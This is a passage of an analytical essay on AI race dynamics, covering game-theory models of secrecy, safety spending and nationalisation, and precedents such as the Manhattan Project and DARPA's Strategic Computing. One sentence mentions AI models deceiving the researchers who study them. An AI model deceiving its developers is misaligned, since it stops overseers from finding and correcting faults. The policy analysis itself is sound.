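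Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which methods would work. The assumption fits companies in 2026 less well, because they test their models constantly and publish many of the scores.

### What the teams know about each other

In one of the model's two other versions, information is private, so each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of s = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1, or full safety if x is at least K. Weaker teams therefore take more risk.

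With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the key quantity is Δ, the best team's lead over the second best. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. This is worthwhile only if the payoff from winning, s − Δ, is greater than the payoff from losing, s(1 − e). The leader can therefore take precautions up to s = Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, or full precautions if Δ is at least e.

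Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risks. The last column shows a worked example for two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; otherwise (K/µ)^n/(n + 1) | 1/3 |
| All capabilities | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) | 5/12 |

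In the example, the race is completely safe with no information because µ equals en. With private information, K is 2, so each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader is at least 1 ahead in a quarter of cases and takes full precautions. In the other three-quarters, the lead is smaller and the risk averages 5/9, so the overall risk is 5/12.

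Secrecy lowers the risk here because it stops teams from learning that they are in a close race. A strong team that can't see its rivals assumes it is probably well ahead, but it cuts its precautions if it learns that a rival is almost level. When each team knows only its own strength, the winner is likely to have cut its precautions only if all the teams are weak.

This benefit depends on enmity. When µ is below e, public information is safer than private under the formulas for any enmity below 1. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 2/3 if capabilities are public and 7/9 if they are private. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is high.

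"Racing to the Precipice" also warns in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. For two teams with µ = 2 and enmity at 0.5, the paper's formulas give a risk of 23% with public information and 19% with private information. If secrecy raised enmity to 1 by making the teams more suspicious, the risk with private information would be 33%, which is higher than the risk with public information and enmity at 0.5.

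### Merging firms into national projects

Armstrong and his co-authors thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They did not discuss nationalisation. The following application is new, uses invented enmity figures to show how the model behaves, and keeps µ at 1.

Suppose three firms compete with fairly mild enmity of 0.4. With no information, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(3 × 0.4), or 1/6. Governments then merge the firms into two hostile national projects, each of which considers the other's success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). The risk rises to 1 − 1/(2 × 1), or 1/2, even though there are fewer teams. But if there had been five firms with enmity of 0.8, the same merger would have reduced the risk from 3/4 to 1/2.

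| Competitors | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms, e = 0.4 | 17% | 58% | 46% |
| Two national projects, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five firms, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

When teams have no information, merging them reduces the risk only if it lowers the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. This product is 1.2 for the three firms, so merging them into two projects would reduce the risk only if enmity stayed below 0.6. For the five firms the product is 4. Merging them into two could not increase the risk, because enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model and the new product would be at most 2.

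Even if enmity stays the same, merging teams can increase the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is about 1.3% for five teams and 3% for two. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

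A national project might also be more capable than the firms it absorbed, since it could pool their researchers and chips. The model leaves this out, drawing the merged team's capability from the same range as before. Nobody knows how to measure the enmity of a firm or a government on the model's scale, either. Still, the calculation shows that counting competitors isn't enough to tell whether nationalisation would calm a race.

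### Luck, and the chance to respond

In the 2013 model, the most capable team at a given level of risk always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A higher value of its parameter m makes a small lead more decisive. If one state outperforms the other by 0.1, its chance of winning is 62% at m = 5 and over 99% at m = 50.

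More decisive races, in which a small lead matters more, are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners. When luck matters more and a small lead matters little, public information is safer than private information, because a state that knows where it stands has less reason to take risks out of fear that it is behind. When a race is highly decisive and enmity is high, secrecy is safer, as in the 2013 model. In one example with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer when decisiveness (m) reaches 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

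The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's strength. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly instead of giving up, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet weakness might have prevented the build-up. This single case makes it plausible that such uncertainty can intensify a race, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

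Their model also shows that both states invest less in safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. And if one state cares less about a disaster, its rival also becomes less careful. The authors think this could happen when a democracy races against an autocracy, though that is an assumption about how such governments behave.

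Both models allow each side to choose its safety level only once. Real developers can also use information about a rival to react to what it does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, after which a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

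When racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In the alternative, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety level and waits for either safety research or its rival. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance at the speed of that research.

Suppose that two firms would each increase their profits by 10% a year if both raced, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms kept to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year. In the model, the two firms together do better by pacing if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 5% a year. But each firm might still do better by breaking away while the other waits, so their shared interest does not guarantee restraint. Of the two patterns, only racing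 is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive. This is the opposite of the 2013 result because information here lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. Whether openness is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether rivals can respond to what they learn in ways other than cutting corners.

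Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but states care about more than profits. The model also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. If the firms took that harm into account, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### When safer technology raises the risk

If government-funded safety research makes a technology safer, a state may respond by deploying it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this possibility with a model of two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

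In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, with enmity at 0.3, safety research can backfire by making states more willing to deploy the most powerful version of the technology. When that version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Above about 20%, there is a much more cautious equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything if one is ahead, and both deploy only the weaker version if the other catches up.

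If researchers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, the overall risk in the example rises from about 4% to about 17%. Each deployment is safer, but the risk rises because the states no longer wait. A large enough improvement would make the race safer than it was at the start, because the states could not become any more reckless. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, since the states may already be deploying the most dangerous version.

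These figures assume that states always find the least risky equilibrium available, and the effect depends on states knowing about the improvement. Fudenberg and Koh find, more encouragingly, that faster safety research favours pacing because it lets firms advance further without danger. But racing remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to the firms' maximum speed. Government funding should therefore do good if it supports research that makes waiting more rewarding, but it may do harm if it supports research that makes a reckless deployment only slightly less risky.

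An AI race can be more dangerous when one state is moderately behind than when the race is close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is moderately behind and hates its rival may deploy early because early deployment could succeed and it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can achieve the same military effect with a version it understands better. If it is hopelessly behind, or does not much mind losing, it waits. A policy of keeping a rival one step behind could therefore leave that rival in the most dangerous position.

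### When regulation helps

The models so far treat governments as competitors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) considers when to regulate the competitors. In the model, developers race through a number of steps to a large prize. A safe developer works at speed 1 and pays for precautions, while an unsafe one works at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

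When the prize is close, safe development is better for the group if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, because developers who are all unsafe finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only if no setback occurs. Safe behaviour spreads only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. Between these two thresholds, safe development is better for the group but does not spread.

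If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers choose safety on their own. Between the limits, they cut corners even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe, and regulation helps. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development is better for the group and that regulation would reduce welfare.

This last conclusion depends on who would be harmed and how badly. A one-in-three chance of a setback may be acceptable if a company would lose an investment, but not if a city's residents would die. Han and his co-authors report that their results hold when the competitors share the harm, but they measure welfare as the average benefit to the competitors. If people outside the race would also suffer, regulation could be worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

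When the prize is many steps away, the income from each step matters more than finishing first. Developers may then be more cautious than is best for the group, by the same measure, and Han and his co-authors recommend encouraging risk-taking in some of these cases. A regulator would therefore have to know how near AGI is and how dangerous the shortcuts are, and experts disagree widely about both.

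The model includes a simple form of inspection, in which an unsafe developer has a fixed chance of being caught and losing its earnings for that step. It includes no reason for a government to inspect honestly, especially one that owned a competitor. A state can also use taxes and contracts to gain some influence over a race without running its own project. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri of a race inside one country, in which taxing development and using public procurement can encourage cooperation and reduce risk.

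The results also depend on how the players make decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a repeated race between two companies, where an unsafe round brings 1.5 units of progress and a safe one brings 1. The language models followed more extreme policies than people did. So even with fixed rules, a mathematical model that assumes the wrong kind of player can predict the wrong behaviour.

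### Whether states would choose to pause

People who think that a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view, which they oppose, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If neither side races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets less than 3 but more than 0. Racing therefore gives each side more points whatever the other does.

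The conclusion follows from how the payoffs are ranked, so the argument is about whether that ranking is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies that each value their own capability minus a multiple of the other's, and concludes that both will reduce alignment to the lowest workable level. But the formula doesn't include the harm from a disaster or give alignment any other value, so if alignment slows capability, even a country that felt no rivalry would neglect alignment.

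Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modeled as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race only if the other races. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and the obstacle to cooperation is each side's fear that the other will race, not a wish to get ahead.

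A shared danger does not always produce restraint, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players such as the United States and China, finds a "cancellation effect". The payoffs in a related model, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), show how this can work. Suppose AGI would be worth 30 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. The leader spends 10 to develop AGI and keeps 80% of its value, while the follower gets the rest. The leader's expected payoff is 19.2 − 20 − 10, or −10.8, and the follower's is 4.8 − 20, or −15.2. The expected disaster loss of 20 is the same for both, so it cancels out when the payoffs are compared, and leading is better than following by 4.4.

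Both states would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. The expected loss of 20 from a disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. This holds only if the state believes that its rival will build AGI regardless and will be just as likely to cause a disaster. If its own restraint could persuade the rival to stop, the expected loss would affect its decision.

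*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of game in one model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state gains 1 from a safe win and loses C in a catastrophe. The other inputs are the gap between the states, how much of the benefit goes to the winner, and how uncertain the technology is.

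If the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the authors' scale), the formulas give two thresholds for C:

- Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. In an unequal race where one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, and C is 2, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, each regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

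When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still eventually wins, and with no risk, so the pause is not quite a moratorium in the ordinary sense. The choice is between fast, risky development and slower, perfectly safe development, which makes pausing look better than it would if it delayed the benefits indefinitely or left some danger. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper cites opinion polls and government action as signs that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. These are evidence of concern, but nobody can derive a value of C from them.

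Two 2026 RAND studies also model states as players. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Roussel, Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares strategies while allowing for earnings along the way and for different beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root) works through a series of games and finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

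### Inspection, sabotage and bargaining

Besides choosing how fast to develop AI, states can inspect each other's projects, spy on them, attack them or make a deal. Emery-Xu and his co-authors note that their model leaves out spying, voluntary disclosure and agreements, among other things.

The model by Roussel and his co-authors can be used to estimate how much inspection would help. When the states are evenly matched, uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. At C = 5, it needs to be only about 20% sure. Reliable inspection would therefore matter most to states that consider a catastrophe bad but not overwhelmingly bad. If C were 1, inspection alone would achieve nothing, since each state would want to race even after confirming that the other had paused.

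Sabotage could make an AI race safer or more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking an AI monopoly, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. In the 2013 model, an attack that slowed the leader without stopping it would increase the risk. With public information and e = 1, cutting the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the risk from 40% to 70%.

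*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority enforces the pact, so both sides must continue to prefer it to racing. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is nearly level has a good chance of winning and would give up a lot by signing. AGI may also be harder to bargain over than a narrower technology, because sharing useful AI discoveries might help the rival build the system it had promised not to build.

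*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* assumes that developers must pay to find partners and verify each agreement. These costs can make direct cooperation unprofitable, so the paper adds an intermediary to its model. When there are only a few developers, they can easily identify one another and notice violations, but they still have to pay for verification. Merging companies into national projects would reduce the number of parties to a deal, but it would also place the facilities that inspectors need to see under military secrecy.

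Most of these models treat a state as one player with one set of aims. Roussel and his co-authors concede that a governing party facing an election may make choices that harm its country in the long run. The people running a national project would also have their own interests. In the 2013 model, an AI that did exactly what its government wanted would count as a success worth 1, even if the government used it to stay in power permanently. To include that danger, a modeller would have to treat the winner's citizens as separate players with their own payoffs and some way to resist.

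## The historical record of state-run and secret technology projects

The closest precedents for a state AGI project are government projects on nuclear weapons, missiles and codes, and an earlier American attempt to build intelligent machines. People inside state projects have disagreed about the purpose of the work, and most have known only a small part of it.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the American atomic bomb programme in 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took command. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, which Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. In 1944 it consumed 0.4% of US economic output, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms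 races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. Most of the rest went to factories in Tennessee and Washington State that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. Nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work, so General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, funded several at once.

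Groves insisted on compartmentation, a rule that workers should learn only what their jobs required. Most workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium site, did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to relax the rule inside the laboratory because the physicists needed to discuss problems to solve them.

At Oak Ridge, the army's secrecy rule put workers in danger. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and found them storing uranium solution in a way that might have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them how the material behaved, for security reasons. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, who insisted that the workers had to know, and the army agreed to tell them. A secret AI project could repeat this mistake if it kept the results of safety tests from the staff who ran the model.

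Compartmentation also weakened political control. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was looking for waste in war production, asked about the Manhattan Project's plants, and the Secretary of War persuaded him not to investigate them. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president, and three months later his government ordered the army to use the atomic bomb.

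Groves kept the secret from the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British team and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. British officials had vetted him, and the Americans relied on that vetting. Compartmentation did little to stop him because, as a theorist, he needed to know how the bomb worked. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test.

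In the essay *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield writes that the Soviets could catch up so quickly only because of "immense espionage". This is probably too strong, since the historian David Holloway estimated that they could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Stolen plans saved time but did not provide uranium or factories. Stolen model weights, however, would be the finished product, so a single spy could do more damage to an AI project.

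In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. This partly supports Eugen Leitl's claim on the SL4 list that the disappearance of leading researchers would expose a large secret project. However, Flerov was an expert, and most Americans had no idea what the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers were doing.

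### Why the work continued without a German rival

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, since its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg.

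Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos the following month. He had joined because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. He also recalled being shocked when Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers accused Rotblat of planning to spy for Moscow. He refuted the charge but had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. No other scientist is known to have resigned because the German threat had ended.

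Rotblat later said that many of the scientists who stayed wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, he said, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Groves had never shared the scientists' view of the project's purpose. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy.

The United States was still fighting Japan after the threat of a German bomb had gone, and its generals had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. The Manhattan Project's continuation during the war therefore does not prove that governments cannot stop a race once its reason has gone. But the work continued after the war too, and the American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 50 in 1948, when no other country had any. Rotblat's departure from the project could not start a debate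 because hardly anyone knew why he had left. If a government wants to be able to stop an AGI project, it should decide beforehand what evidence about a rival would end the work, and show that evidence to people whose jobs do not depend on the project.

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and operate the plants that could make material for bombs, because inspectors might fail to catch a government misusing its own plants. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to present the plan at the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

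The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs before any system of control. Under either proposal, one side would have had to give up its advantage first and trust the other to follow. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never adopted.

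*Are you really in a race?* blames the failure of the talks on both American lack of interest and Stalin's distrust. There is evidence for each. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and obtained Fuchs's description of the bomb. In Stafford and Trager's model of such bargains, a rival with a good chance of catching up has little reason to sign. Belfield suggests that talks might have gone better if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953, but there is no way to check this.

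The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years in the 1940s, but this did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. It did not gain control over the Soviet Union or even prevent the Soviets from building a bomb. A lead in AGI might be easier to exploit, because a developer can copy software much faster than a factory can build bombs.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Martin and Halina, writing in 2019, identified five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project:

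- The basic science of the bomb already existed in 1942, while nobody understands the principles of intelligence.
- The bomb was a narrow technical problem and its first test left no doubt of success. Researchers do not agree on how to recognise AGI.
- Refugees from Europe had joined a strong generation of American physicists, and the war allowed the government to bring most of the experts into one effort. AI researchers work for many competing employers.
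- One government concentrated an unprecedented sum on a single project.
- The staff believed that they were racing Hitler, and no fear about AI was as immediate.

The funding gap has since closed. By 2026 the largest technology companies were each spending more than $30 billion on equipment in a few months, though they were still competing with one another. The sense of urgency could also return quickly, because it depends on what people believe about a rival, even if they are mistaken. The Manhattan Project's scientists, for example, overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb.

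The state of the science and the clarity of the goal matter most for AGI, and they matter more for safety than for capability. Developers have a method that keeps producing more capable models, although they cannot fully explain why it works. A government could therefore buy some progress with chips and electricity, much as the Manhattan Project did with factories. Alignment has no comparable method, and no test that would show success as clearly as the 1945 Trinity test showed that the bomb worked. A crash programme might therefore speed up capability far more than safety.

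Even the Manhattan Project ran into an unexpected problem in 1944, when Emilio Segrè's measurements showed that plutonium from the new reactors would begin to react too early in the simplest bomb design. Los Alamos had to switch to a much harder design. It succeeded within a year, partly because its physicists could identify exactly what had gone wrong, whereas AI researchers who find that a model has deceived them often cannot identify the cause that precisely.

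The only similarity Martin and Halina accept is political, in that the people who build a powerful technology seldom decide how governments use it. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists warned in the Franck Report that using the atomic bomb in war would set off an arms race. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilárd asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender, but the petition apparently never reached him. AI researchers who expect to influence a state project from the inside would need something besides expertise, such as a legal right to be heard outside the chain of command.

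Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in the private sector until governments had to regulate it. The comparison suits the spread of AI products through the economy, but it is less helpful for the leading models, which only a few companies train.

### Strategic Computing

The US military has already tried to build intelligent machines. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent just over $1 billion on a programme called Strategic Computing, which Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes in detail. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan promised a product to each service.

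| Application | What the plan promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (army) | A robot scout that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | It averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 demonstration, and DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate (air force) | A computer assistant for navigation, tactics and monitoring the aircraft | It yielded useful components, but the programme ended before the full assistant existed |
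| Battle management (navy) | Software to assess forces and plan operations | The Pacific Fleet used one part to do 15 hours of staff work in 90 minutes |

The vehicle's main problem was vision. Shadows, patches of asphalt and mud on the road confused its software, and no single program worked in all conditions. Martin Marietta, the contractor, had to prepare for frequent public demonstrations, so it looked for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through the next one and had little time to test new research. The army, the vehicle's intended user, showed little interest in it.

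The plan also set dates for breakthroughs that nobody knew how to make. It called for software that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. Engineers had to start designing applications before the research behind them had been done. Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing, which had to invent its components, with the Apollo programme, whose managers had most of theirs in hand or within reach and could concentrate on making them work together. Strategic Computing also went through at least eight management schemes, and budget cuts disrupted it in 1986 and 1987.

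Strategic Computing still produced real progress in speech recognition and in computers that use thousands of processors at once. Some people credited a logistics program called DART with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

But the planners had chosen expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had put little emphasis on neural networks, the approach behind today's leading models. A later vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University used neural networks to drive at up to 100 km/h. Backing the wrong method does limited damage while other laboratories are free to try different ones. If a national project absorbed all the country's leading researchers and computing power, the same mistake could delay progress by years.

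Classification slowed the work too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a planning system for the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson but had no security clearance. Each time they improved the system, navy staff had to remove the secret data before sending it back to them, so the researchers guessed what the data contained and tested their work on made-up data.

Strategic Computing is the closest precedent in its aims. Its failure shows that a budget and a timetable cannot make up for missing ideas, which is a serious warning to anyone who plans to solve alignment by a fixed date. It does not show that a state would fail to build AGI now, because the program had far less money than the Manhattan Project and its computers were far less powerful than today's.

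### Military grants for basic research

Military funders can influence research without running it. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, collected 7,187 documents from US defence grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. They found that calls for "basic" research, which is supposedly done with no particular use in mind, often specified a military use. A fellowship for "blue sky" research required projects to relate to long-term national security needs. An army programme for historically Black colleges suggested that work on laser sensing could help aim artillery.

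Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". When inviting research proposals, military funders praise a technique, point out that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to make it work there. Each partial success then becomes a reason for more military funding.

This suggests that scientists may have reason to object to a military grant even when the research is open. The results may be public, but the funder has helped choose the question, and applicants learn to present their ideas in terms of its needs. The grant calls show what officials wanted, but not how much the researchers' work changed. Widder and colleagues did not try to measure how common the pattern was.

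The documents also suggest that the Pentagon has followed AI research more than it has led it. In calls for proposals from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and in several they told applicants not to use it. Officials began to treat deep learning as inevitable only around 2020, years after companies and universities had adopted it.

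### The attempt to restrict cryptography

The US government tried to silence cryptographers in the 1970s, as Hibbard said. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The following year, an NSA employee warned a professional society that presenting such work at international meetings might break arms export laws. Hellman took legal advice and presented his group's papers anyway.

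In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. The NSA then settled for asking researchers to submit papers for voluntary review, and academic cryptography continued to grow. Cryptography now protects online banking and shopping, so successful censorship would have done considerable harm.

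British government mathematicians discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography several years before outside researchers found them independently. Their agency kept the work secret until 1997, so secrecy delayed the mathematicians' credit much longer than it kept the ideas from the public.

A government would probably struggle to suppress a new AI training method, because researchers in many countries are working on the same problems. Model weights are different, because nobody can rediscover them by reasoning alone. This is a reason to guard the weights closely while allowing researchers to publish more freely about safety, where outside criticism is most useful.

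### Races built on false estimates

The missile gap shows how secrecy can prolong a mistake. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, but in 1961 they had four. John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the gap, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024).

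Army and navy analysts had doubted the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but officials set their objections aside. The corrected estimate of June 1961 was so highly classified that few people could see it. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, was one of them. The new estimate invalidated almost all the secret studies he had worked on for years. It also undermined their assumption that Moscow was seeking world conquest, since the Soviets could have built many more missiles and had chosen not to.

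*Are you really in a race?* gives two further examples. In the mid-1950s the United States built up a fleet of over 2,500 bombers while expecting the Soviets to have hundreds, but in 1956 the Soviets had only 30 of their new long-range model. In the 1970s Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the Americans had already closed theirs.

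Strategic Computing partly fits this pattern. Congress backed it largely out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Some of the American programme's supporters later judged that the Japanese project had been on the wrong track from the start.

Belfield chose his cases because they were mistakes, so we cannot use them to estimate how often fear of a rival is unfounded. He also gives an example of underestimating a rival, an American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. A mistaken race can begin with a reasonable decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany's programme. The better criticism is that their leaders did not reconsider when they knew more.

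### Which cases people remember

Advocates of large state projects often cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but rarely Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress. They suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. The agency commissioned their history but later withdrew its support. The official responsible feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. Classified failures are even harder to count, since the public may never learn that the projects existed.

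The government also relied on outside organizations for its famous successes. In the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant, subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Private contractors have built most American military technology since. These projects therefore provide little evidence about whether civil servants can develop advanced technology without companies, but better evidence about what happens when the state chooses the goal, pays for the work and controls the information.

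A handful of cases is too few to establish a success rate for state projects. If three of five randomly chosen projects had succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The actual uncertainty is greater because writers do not choose their cases at random.

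## What surveys and simulation exercises found

Because there are so few historical cases, researchers have also surveyed people about state involvement in AI and observed how they behave in simulated crises. The opinions of AI researchers and voters matter because a government that wanted its own AGI project would need researchers to work on it and voters to tolerate it.

### AI researchers and the military

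*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had written papers for leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019. Respondents imagined that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and rated how much they trusted each one to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

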